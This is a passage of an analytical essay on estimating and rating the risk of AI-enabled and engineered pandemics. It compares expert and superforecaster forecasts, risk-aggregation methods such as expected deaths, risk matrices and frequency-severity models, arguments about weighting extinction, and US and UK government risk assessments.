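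The early pass on the virology test shows clearly that experts underestimated the speed of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence that the risk has grown fivefold, to 1.5% a year. The forecasters gave that figure for a world in which they had learned something new about AI from a test result. They may have pictured a system that could also coach a beginner through months of laboratory work, and the later trial found that doing well on written questions doesn't guarantee this.

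The participants also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That figure fell to 0.4% when two measures were added. AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

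That forecast is encouraging, but the experts assumed that both measures were in force. The 0.4% therefore doesn't include the chance that governments never pass the law or that someone releases an equally capable model without protections.

The 0.3% baseline is twice Righetti's 0.15%, although it counts only epidemics at least ten times as deadly. Both estimates can be right because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about every human cause, including states and laboratory accidents. But they aren't independent, because Righetti used answers from the same survey when he estimated ability, evasion and attempts, and his superforecaster reviewers had taken part in it.

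### The 2022 tournament and the extinction dispute

Forecasts for epidemics of 100,000 deaths can't show how likely a catastrophe is. The main source for that is still the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialised in biological risk. The medians below are for engineered pathogens by 2100. They come from the tournament's report, as cited in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024).

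| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| More than 10% dies | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The groups disagree more as the outcome gets worse. Dividing the extinction figure by the 10% figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, about 1% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen therefore accounts for a factor of nearly five in the hundredfold gap, and disagreement about whether humanity would survive it accounts for a factor of about twenty.

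The second disagreement is largely about matters covered earlier, such as whether a disease could reach isolated communities and how few people could sustain the species. The evidence on those matters makes an estimate of one in four look high for a disease alone. The experts may have had in mind attackers who would keep trying, or AI systems that would kill the survivors. The organisers didn't ask for written reasons on these questions, so nobody can check.

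Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters, so the experts' median is one person's answer. The experts were also not typical of their field. More than half of the original 14 were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, and Williams and her colleagues expect the participants to be more worried than, say, attendees of a global health security conference.

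The superforecasters' extinction estimate was also unstable. Their median fell within months, from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it. The experts' median stayed at 1% throughout.

Dividing one median by another can also mislead, because the two may come from different forecasters. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 1%. Dividing the median for extinction (0.9%) by the median for catastrophe (4%) gives about a 23% chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 0.25% and 10%, with a median of 10%. The tournament's 1% and 25% could be misleading in the same way. The hundredfold gap in the extinction forecasts doesn't depend on this calculation.

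### Why Clancy's figures are lower

Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote the report, wanted to know whether faster science would do more harm than good. He estimated the chance of extinction given an engineered pandemic at 0.2% for the superforecasters and 3.9% for the experts. These figures are far below 1% and 25% respectively, mainly because he starts from a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity rather than 10%. Many more pandemics meet the lower threshold, so a smaller share of them end in extinction.

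To calculate this, he first adjusted the forecasts to exclude futures in which something else had already ended humanity or AI had transformed the economy. He then assumed that a more dangerous period would begin in about 2037 and that the risk would stay constant afterwards. For the experts, this gave a 0.58% annual chance of a pandemic and a 0.023% annual chance of extinction. The extinction figure is 3.9% of the pandemic figure. The superforecasters' figures were 0.08% for a pandemic and 0.00016% for extinction.

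Clancy's constant pandemic rate lowers the experts' result. The experts expected most of the danger to fall before 2050, but he fitted the rate to that period and then carried it forward to 2100. At 0.58% a year from 2037, the chance of at least one pandemic by 2100 is about 31%, whereas the experts' own forecast, after his adjustment, was 14.6%. Overcounting pandemics makes each one look less likely to end in extinction. Dividing the experts' original forecasts, 1% by 10.25%, gives about 10%. The same division for the superforecasters gives 0.25%, close to Clancy's figure.

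Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and regards the tournament as the best source available, partly because participants debated one another and could win prizes for accuracy. But those advantages apply least to the disputed estimates. Teams discussed the chance of losing 1% of humanity, but the organisers excluded the questions about losing 10% and about extinction from discussion because they feared participants would write down dangerous ideas. The accuracy prizes covered only questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030.

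Williams lists older estimates of biological risk over roughly a century, which range from 0.01% to the 3.3% Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice*, though they are for different outcomes. The tournament's two groups fall near opposite ends of that range, so the older estimates don't resolve their disagreement.

### A survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much higher number. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, each rating severity only for the risks within their expertise. For each risk, they spread their probability over a five-point scale of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

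For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21% over five years (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and companies carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to 12%. Only 27% of the experts named this category among their top three concerns, but that was more than named any other.

A 21% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 4.6% a year, some fifteen times the 0.3% in the 2025 biology forecasts. But the 21% covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, radiological and nuclear arms as well as bioweapons, and the study gives no separate figure for biology. An expert who expected a hugely expensive cyberattack and no biological attack could have given the same answer.

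The definition of "catastrophic" widens the gap. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, following a US government figure, so a million deaths would be worth almost $9 trillion, nearly ninety times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture.

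Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the other studies report medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10%. The answers may also be too high overall. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. When a scale has a box marked "catastrophic", people may put a few percent in it whatever the risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The numbers are more useful for comparing one AI risk with another than for rating a pandemic.

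### Whether anyone can check these forecasts

Forecasters can normally show their skill by being right repeatedly, but they can almost never do this with rare events. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No single five-year period could show whether 50% was right. Smaller probabilities would take far longer to check, since an epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance happens about once in 333 years, and one with a 1.5% chance about once in 67.

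Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved quickly. Williams considers it an open question whether their accuracy carries over to forecasts that extend to 2100. The experts know more biology, but both groups misjudged the virology test. Neither group has shown that it can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. People may choose answers such as 1% and 0.01% partly as round numbers that mean "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely".

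Changes in risk are probably easier to judge than the absolute level of risk. A forecaster who misjudges how many people want to cause an epidemic will get the baseline wrong, but may still be right that screening orders for genetic material would cut the risk by more than half. The 2025 result on safeguards is therefore more useful than the 0.3% baseline, at least for deciding what to do.

Assessors can also make short-term forecasts. Williams suggests forecasting how many firms screen their orders voluntarily, how many people graduate in virology and how quickly AI improves at biology. Within a few years, the results would show who understands the intermediate steps. They would do much less to settle the hundredfold disagreement about the probability of extinction, which depends on what happens after an unprecedented disaster.

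## Combining probability, severity and recoverability in one rating

An assessor who has estimated a risk's probability, death toll and prospects for recovery still needs a rule for combining them. The common rules require different inputs and lose different information, so they can rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

### Expected deaths

The simplest rule multiplies the deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

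expected deaths = sum of (probability × deaths)

Because the answer is a number of lives, an assessor can compare a pandemic with malaria or road accidents.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' medians were a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. The biorisk experts' medians were 3% and 1%. The first figure in each pair includes extinction, so subtracting the second gives the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million.

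| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 0.79% | 2% |
| Expected deaths from such a catastrophe | at least 6.3 million | at least 16 million |
| Chance of extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.8 million | 80 million |

Catastrophes short of extinction account for at least eight times as many expected deaths as extinction on the superforecasters' figures, but extinction accounts for up to five times as many as those catastrophes on the experts' figures. The calculation counts only people alive today, so someone who accepts the experts' probabilities can rank extinction first without holding any view about future generations.

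The experts' order could reverse, because 800 million is only the minimum toll. If catastrophes short of extinction killed more than 4 billion people on average, they would account for more expected deaths than extinction. Clancy's report gives the experts' chance of a catastrophe as 4% instead of 3%, which would lower that threshold to about 2.7 billion. A higher toll wouldn't reverse the superforecasters' order, since it would only widen the gap. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead, for the same reason as dividing them.

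Expected deaths also do not show how the harm is distributed. The certain death of 80 million people and a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion both come to 80 million expected deaths, but the first leaves 99% of humanity alive to rebuild. Two equally likely pandemics that each kill a billion people also get the same result, even if society recovers from only one of them. An assessor can add famine deaths to the total, but including the loss to later generations requires deciding how much it should count.

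### Risk matrices

A risk matrix requires much less precise inputs. The assessor chooses one of perhaps five likelihood classes and one of five impact classes, and the cell where they meet gives a colour or a score. People without statistical training can use a matrix, even when nobody could defend an exact probability. However, the output is only a rough order of priority, so adding the scores together or dividing them by the cost of prevention gives no meaningful result.

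The definition of the top impact class matters greatly for biological risks. If the class begins at one million deaths, it covers everything up to 8 billion, an 8,000-fold range. A pandemic that killed 1.1 million people, far fewer than Covid-19 did, would be in the same class as human extinction. If the two were equally likely, they would get the same score, although extinction would involve about 7,000 times as many expected deaths. The class would also stay the same if AI helped someone create an agent that killed 2 billion people instead of 2 million, so the score wouldn't reflect the added severity.

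The five-level scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts has this kind of cap. A percentage point assigned to the top level counts the same whether the expert was imagining a million deaths or human extinction. The scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, but has no separate area for permanence. This matters less for the survey's purpose of comparing AI risks over five years than it would for rating existential catastrophes.

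In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices have problems beyond the top class. He found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10%. A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose each class covers a tenfold range. A 0.9% chance of 900,000 deaths comes to 8,100 expected deaths, while a 0.11% chance of 1.1 million deaths comes to about 1,200. Both probabilities fall in the class from 0.1% to 1%, but 1.1 million deaths falls in a higher impact class than 900,000. The second risk therefore gets the higher rating, even though it has about one-seventh of the expected deaths.

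Cox found that risk matrices could do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Pandemics fit that pattern, so his criticism applies especially strongly to them.

The people who fill in a matrix can add their own errors. JPT's *Risk management*, which examined 30 petroleum-engineering papers that recommended matrices as best practice, lists centring bias, a tendency to avoid the highest and lowest classes, among the known problems. For example, an assessor might rate a pandemic that could end civilization one class below the top because the top class sounded alarmist.

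An organisation could reduce some of these problems by adding classes that begin at 10 million, 100 million and a billion deaths, and by recording separately whether society could recover. If each probability and severity class covers a tenfold range, summing the class numbers tracks expected deaths better than multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Even then, two risks with the same total could differ almost a hundredfold in expected deaths.

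### Curves of frequency against number killed

Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often draw a curve instead of using classes. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of events that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and check whether the curve rises above it. The Netherlands has used a limit for industrial accidents under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. That limit deliberately gives large accidents more weight than their expected deaths alone would justify.

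The tournament medians supply three points for such a curve, though they are probabilities by 2100 instead of annual frequencies.

| Deaths from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80 million (1% of humanity) | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 800 million (10%) | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nearly 8 billion (extinction) | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters consider 800 million deaths 5 times less likely than 80 million, and the experts consider it 3.4 times less likely. The superforecasters consider extinction 80 times less likely than 800 million deaths, but the experts consider it only 3 times less likely. As with the power laws described earlier, a shallow curve puts more of the expected deaths in the larger events. The two groups' expected deaths lead to opposite rankings because the experts' curve stays shallow up to extinction, while the superforecasters'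 drops steeply between 800 million deaths and extinction.

A complete curve gives more information than expected deaths alone. On linear axes, the area under it equals the expected deaths, and its shape shows which sizes of event contribute most. But to draw it, the assessor needs a frequency for events of every size, and the historical record contains no events of the largest sizes. If the curves for two risks cross, ranking them requires a further rule.

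Recoverability is missing here too, because the horizontal axis counts only deaths. An assessor could draw a separate curve for events that cause unrecoverable collapse. But that would require knowing how often a given death toll leads to such a collapse, and no validated model provides that figure.

### Frequency-severity models

Insurers often estimate separately how many disasters will occur and how much each will cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose using this approach for catastrophic risks from AI. They start from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process:

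X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, and each loss comes from the same distribution, with mean ξ. The expected total loss is λ × t × ξ.

For example, suppose that human-caused epidemics occur once a century on average and kill an average of 2.5 million people each. Over ten years, the expected toll is 0.01 × 10 × 2.5 million, or 250,000 deaths, but there is a 90% chance that no such epidemic occurs. If the size of each epidemic follows an exponential distribution, the standard deviation of the ten-year toll is about 1.1 million, more than four times the expected value. A government can use the model to estimate the chance of exceeding a budget or a hospital system's capacity, which it can't calculate from expected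 deaths alone.

The main difficulty is finding values for λ and ξ when no such event has happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has thought of. They suggest that one team should write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate each scenario's probability and losses. An agency would then update its total and commission another scenario. They base this on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional attack, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

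Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst misses by relying on history. If the analyst notices imagined risks with probability π, the estimate falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the expected loss from those risks. If that loss is 10,000 deaths a year and π is 0.3, the estimate is 7,000 deaths too low. The formula assumes that the underwriters' numbers are right on average, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a vivid scenario could raise every estimate. They recognise this danger and discuss what happens when "hyperanxious" estimates push a risk past the point at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology.

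The model also has limits that better estimates wouldn't remove. It covers only risks that somebody has thought of, and it requires the average loss to be finite. That requirement isn't a problem when losses are counted in deaths, but it is for someone who places no limit on the value of the future. The basic model also assumes that catastrophes are independent of each other and keep arriving at the same rate. It would have to be changed to account for the possibility that one pandemic leaves a society much more vulnerable to another, or for extinction, after which there would be no further losses to count.

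### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

None of these rules includes recoverability unless the assessor adds it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built it into a classification of risks in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks into six categories by scope, meaning how many people they affect (personal, local or global), and intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person (endurable or terminal). He treated probability as a third dimension, and added that a risk is more serious if people's actions can substantially change its probability.

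Bostrom's 2013 version of his grid extended scope across time. Scope has five levels, and the two widest are trans-generational, for harm that lasts many generations, and pan-generational, for harm that affects all or nearly all later ones. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. An existential catastrophe is both pan-generational and crushing. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left society able to recover would be global and crushing. If the same death toll were followed by permanent collapse, the scope would be pan-generational. The grid therefore separates two cases that would be rated the same by expected deaths.

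IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that an earlier version of the scope axis mixes space with time, because "personal", "local" and "global" describe where the harm occurs, while "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts. A disease that wiped out one isolated people would be local and permanent, so it would fit both "local" and "transgenerational". Separate axes for the number of people affected and the duration of the harm would solve this. The objection matters less for existential catastrophes, which are worldwide and permanent.

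Many newer schemes omit recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies AI risks by seven dimensions, none of which is reversibility, although it notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers whether a harm is difficult or impossible to reverse. It also classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as "linear" and largely confined to those directly involved. That may fit a chemical attack, but it poorly describes a pandemic, which spreads through people who had no part in starting it.

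Bostrom's grid is better for sorting outcomes than for ranking them. It doesn't show whether a 1% chance of a global, crushing event is worse than a 0.01% chance of a pan-generational one, or which precaution would help most.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide an extinction into three phases, each with its own defence. At its origin, prevention can stop a catastrophe from starting. While it is scaling up, a response can keep it from becoming a global catastrophe. In the endgame, resilience can keep a global catastrophe from ending the species. The probability of extinction is then

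p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Survival and recovery both affect e, because a catastrophe can end the species by killing everyone or by preventing long-term recovery.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a terrorist release of an engineered virus as malicious in origin, cascading in how it scales, and a "vector" risk in the endgame, because people carry the disease to one another. Isolated communities are a natural defence against a vector risk, but they offer less protection against an "agency" risk, in which someone deliberately seeks out the survivors, as in the scenarios that RAND considered. Mirror bacteria that made farming impossible would be a "habitat" risk. It would be a "capability" risk if survivors permanently lost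 important skills or institutions and a later disaster killed them. One pathogen could lead to several of these endings, and each requires different protection.

Halving any one of the factors halves the probability of extinction, but the effect on expected deaths depends on which one is halved. The tournament medians give only the product of c and g, which is 0.8% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Dividing the extinction medians by these figures gives an e of roughly 1.25% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. The table uses the minimum of 800 million deaths for a catastrophe short of extinction.

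| Change | Superforecasters: extinction risk | Superforecasters: expected deaths | Experts: extinction risk | Experts: expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 7.1 million | 1% | 96 million |
| Halve c or g | 0.005% | 3.6 million | 0.5% | 48 million |
| Halve e | 0.005% | 6.8 million | 0.5% | 60 million |

Halving e saves fewer lives because the catastrophe still happens and still kills at least 800 million people. On the superforecasters' figures, it lowers expected deaths by about 5%, compared with 50% for halving c or g. On the experts' figures, it lowers them by 38%. If the three measures cost the same, an assessor who cares only about extinction would have no preference among them, while one who counts all deaths would choose prevention or response. Halving c would also prevent smaller outbreaks that never become global, a benefit the table leaves out.

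Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to compare relative changes in the three factors, not absolute ones. Lowering c from 20% to 10% halves the risk of extinction, but lowering it from 90% to 80% reduces that risk by only 11%. They also expect the cheapest improvements in each defence to run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three. However, they provide no costs, and a small budget might be best spent on one defence.

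Their formula is correct if each factor is conditional on the one before, but a planner can still go wrong by treating the factors as independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions might slow the spread of a disease while also delaying research on a treatment. A global catastrophe could also weaken every defence against the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse prevention and recovery separately but note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. If a government lost its public health agency, g and e could rise together.

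The numbers also depend on where the catastrophe is defined to begin. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies the three defences to AI, including its misuse for biological weapons, and counts the deployment of a dangerous AI system as the local catastrophe. Someone rating pandemics would more naturally start with an outbreak. Many dangerous systems might be deployed without causing an outbreak, so c would be higher and g lower under the Founders Pledge definition. Both definitions could give the same probability of extinction, but an assessor couldn't take c from one and g from the other.

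Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) divide existential risk differently, into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. They suggest that vulnerability and exposure may contribute most to the collapse of a complex system such as civilization, which fits the earlier evidence on food and power supplies. The three-phase formula has no separate term for unrecoverable collapse. If survivors lived indefinitely as subsistence farmers, the event would not count towards p, although Bostrom would probably call it existential. An assessor who wants to include that outcome has to estimate its probability separately.

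### How much extra weight an unrecoverable loss deserves

On the experts' figures, extinction is probable enough to rank first even if only the deaths it causes are counted. On the superforecasters' figures, it ranks first only if it counts for more than those deaths. They put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, and catastrophes short of extinction account for at least 6.3 million expected deaths, so extinction would have to count as the loss of about 63 billion lives to match them. About 8 billion people are alive now, so the other 55 billion would have to be future people. Someone who counts a future birth as equal to a present death would therefore rank extinction first if they considered a little over four centuries of births, at roughly the present rate of 130 million a year. The period would be longer if catastrophes short of extinction killed more than 800 million people on average.

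Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that many theories of value make even a small reduction in existential risk enormously valuable. He assumes that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which allows for about 10 million billion lives. He concludes that society should prioritize raising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The argument builds on Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between them was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only killing everyone would end human history.

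In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also gives priority to unrecoverable loss, but he doesn't rely only on the number of future people. He argues that extinction would also destroy everything past generations had built and betray the trust they placed in their successors. Those reasons could persuade someone who doubts that we can add up lives that may never begin. They support ranking extinction higher, but they don't show by how much.

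The same reasoning applies to any permanent loss, so estimates of recovery matter a great deal. On the superforecasters' figures, if only 1 in 80 catastrophes short of extinction led to unrecoverable collapse, that outcome would be as likely as extinction. The evidence discussed earlier can't show whether the share is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. An assessor who gives great weight to permanent loss therefore can't treat every catastrophe with survivors as recoverable.

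Some philosophers reject the starting point because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't suffer from missing out on life. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion who died, but the extra 55 billion wouldn't count. The view also seems to imply that we do nothing wrong to people born in 200 years by ruining the world they inherit, if doing so changes which people are born. Many people find that hard to accept, but the dispute remains open, and no evidence about pandemics could settle it.

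### Ruin and heavy tails

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors gave a different reason for extra weight in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss is irreversible and could spread everywhere, because nobody can try again after ruin. An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity might look acceptable once, but the chance of survival falls to 37% after 1,000 repetitions and to less than 1% after 5,000. They would therefore prohibit any activity with a real chance of global ruin unless its supporters could show that it was safe.

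This argument is persuasive for activities that a society intends to repeat indefinitely. It also fits the case against making mirror bacteria, where a ban would sacrifice little. It is less helpful when every choice carries some chance of ruin. Restricting research on viruses might prevent an accident but also delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deliberate attack. A rule that forbids any chance of ruin would forbid both restricting the research and allowing it, so the planner still has to compare probabilities.

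The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion from heavy tails in a 2009 paper on climate change. An expected loss can be infinite if larger losses don't become rare fast enough, as with the power laws fitted to epidemics. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about a catastrophe can make the expected loss infinite when people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. A society might then be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

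William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that the loss has no limit. Deaths from a pandemic do have a limit, but Weitzman's argument still shows that an analyst can't safely ignore the most severe outcomes just because they are improbable. When the loss is limited, the answer depends heavily on the value of avoiding extinction, the same moral question that divides Bostrom from his critics.

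### Objections to giving extinction priority

Critics worry that very large stakes would justify acting on tiny probabilities. With 10 million billion lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a thousand trillion would be worth as much as saving ten people. If a stranger promised to prevent extinction in return for your wallet, the chance that they were telling the truth might be higher than that. Philosophers call this case "Pascal's mugging". Some respond by ignoring probabilities below a threshold, but then the decision can depend on whether they treat a risk as a single threat or divide it into many small ones.

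The forecasts for engineered pandemics are much higher than that. Even the superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100 comes to about 1.3 in a million a year, which is close to the guideline US nuclear regulators have used for the frequency of serious releases from a single reactor. The objection applies more to individual policies. If a new rule removed 1% of a 0.01% risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, and nobody could measure whether it had worked.

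Discounting is a more familiar objection. Governments usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because later generations may be richer and partly because some economists think people may simply prefer the present. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 130 million births every year for ever would count as 13 billion lives, far short of the 55 billion needed for extinction to rank higher on the superforecasters' figures. At 0.1%, they would count as 130 billion, well above that threshold. The ranking changes at a rate of about 0.24%.

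Ord and many other philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. Growing wealth is a reason to discount money, but it doesn't make a person's death matter less. A small discount for the chance that humanity will have died out anyway is easier to defend, and Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics used 0.1% a year to account for it. The discount rate is one of the most important choices in the rating, even when an assessor adopts a standard government rate without comment.

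Model error makes very small probabilities difficult to trust in the first place. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculation showing a tiny risk might itself be wrong. If A stands for the argument being sound and X for the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the superforecasters have a 90% chance of being right about engineered pandemics, and the experts are right otherwise. The chance of extinction becomes 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the superforecasters' figure. Expected deaths from extinction rise from 0.8 million to 8.7 million. They now exceed expected deaths from catastrophes short of extinction, which rise only from 6.3 million to 7.3 million, using the same minimum toll.

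Doubt affects high estimates much less. Someone who starts with the experts' 1% and gives the superforecasters a 10% chance of being right ends up at 0.9%. This asymmetry supports Ord and his colleagues' warning about confident claims that a disaster is almost impossible. The calculation still requires a probability for the case in which the argument fails, and often nobody has a good basis for choosing one. Always choosing a high value could make any disaster look worrying, including the stranger's.

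Giving priority to unrecoverable loss could also lead governments to neglect more likely harms. The superforecasters' estimate of 7.1 million expected deaths, spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 90,000 a year, while malaria kills around 600,000. The experts' estimate of 96 million comes to 1.2 million a year, close to the toll from tuberculosis. Deaths from both diseases are certain to continue without further action, and health workers can count the lives they save. A government that moved money from fighting these diseases to reducing extinction risk would be giving up measurable benefits for very uncertain ones.

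The size of a problem, however, doesn't determine how much good more money would do. Defenders of the priority argue that the world already spends heavily on common diseases and very little on extreme pandemics, so early spending on the neglected risk might achieve more. That is plausible, but it depends on there being effective measures to fund. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, which presents its own rating instrument, mentions a proposal by Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett to measure such risks by the expected benefit of actions to prevent them. Under this approach, faster outbreak detection could rank highly even if the estimate of extinction risk were a hundred times too high, because it would also save lives in ordinary epidemics. The ranking of a sealed refuge would depend much more on that estimate, since a refuge would save few people unless nearly everyone else died.

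## How governments and AI developers apply the ratings

Governments mostly rate events, such as a pandemic, by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. AI developers rate their models by what the models could help someone do, and infer the danger from that. Neither group routinely calculates expected deaths, and none of the main schemes has a scale for recoverability.

### The US assessment

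The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide, or cause extinction, but it sets no minimum death toll. Sundaram and Mani, by contrast, describe a global catastrophe as the loss of at least 10%, and as much as 25%, of the world's population. They note that the criteria for choosing the Act's example hazards remain unclear.

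The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks over the next 30 years. The agencies must then add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. The assessment doesn't restrict anyone's research or products.

RAND carried out the assessment for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, they described the likely consequences, the quality of the evidence and whether the risk would change in the next decade. Like the RAND team that studied extinction a year later, they chose not to focus on probabilities.

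They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk is increasing. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens. Their main finding on AI was that it amplifies other catastrophic risks, including pandemics. They considered the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain because there was little data or rigorous modelling.

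The assessment is most precise about natural hazards. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years and a large asteroid impact about once every 10 million years, but their summary gives no such figure for pandemics. Since 2024, the laboratory trial of novices and the AI-generated viruses that infect bacteria have added to the evidence on AI, but neither provides an estimate of how often pandemics occur.

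Willis and colleagues also list ways to improve response and recovery. For pandemics, they suggest developing medical countermeasures faster and communicating better. For AI, they mark recovery as not applicable because the possible pathways are too uncertain. That gap matters less for AI-enabled pandemics, since survivors would need much the same help whether or not AI had contributed. Food stockpiles and plans to keep government running appear under nuclear war but not under pandemics, which is more surprising because both would help if a disease killed enough workers to interrupt food and power supplies.

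### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK National Risk Register places risks on a matrix with five classes of likelihood and five of impact. For each risk in the 2025 edition, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely variations. They estimate the scenario's likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. The lowest likelihood class is below 0.2%, and the highest is above 25%.

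The impact rating combines several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services. The top class for deaths starts at just over 1,000. In the pandemic scenario, half the UK population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which is about 840,000 deaths. A similar death rate worldwide would mean about 100 million deaths, one-eighth of the 10% threshold. Officials rate the scenario as catastrophic and give it a 5% to 25% chance.

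This method suits a government deciding how many hospital beds and vaccine doses to plan for, but it handles civilization-threatening events poorly. Officials may exclude such events as highly unlikely variations before rating anything, and any they did include would probably fall in the lowest likelihood class. The tournament forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing 10% of humanity, spread evenly to 2100, come to about 0.02% over two years for the superforecasters and 0.08% for the biorisk experts.

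The register describes what recovery would involve but doesn't score recoverability. It also splits up the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic. Natural pandemics have their own entry, a deliberate release falls under chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the government analyses AI separately as a long-term "chronic" risk.

### Thresholds in law

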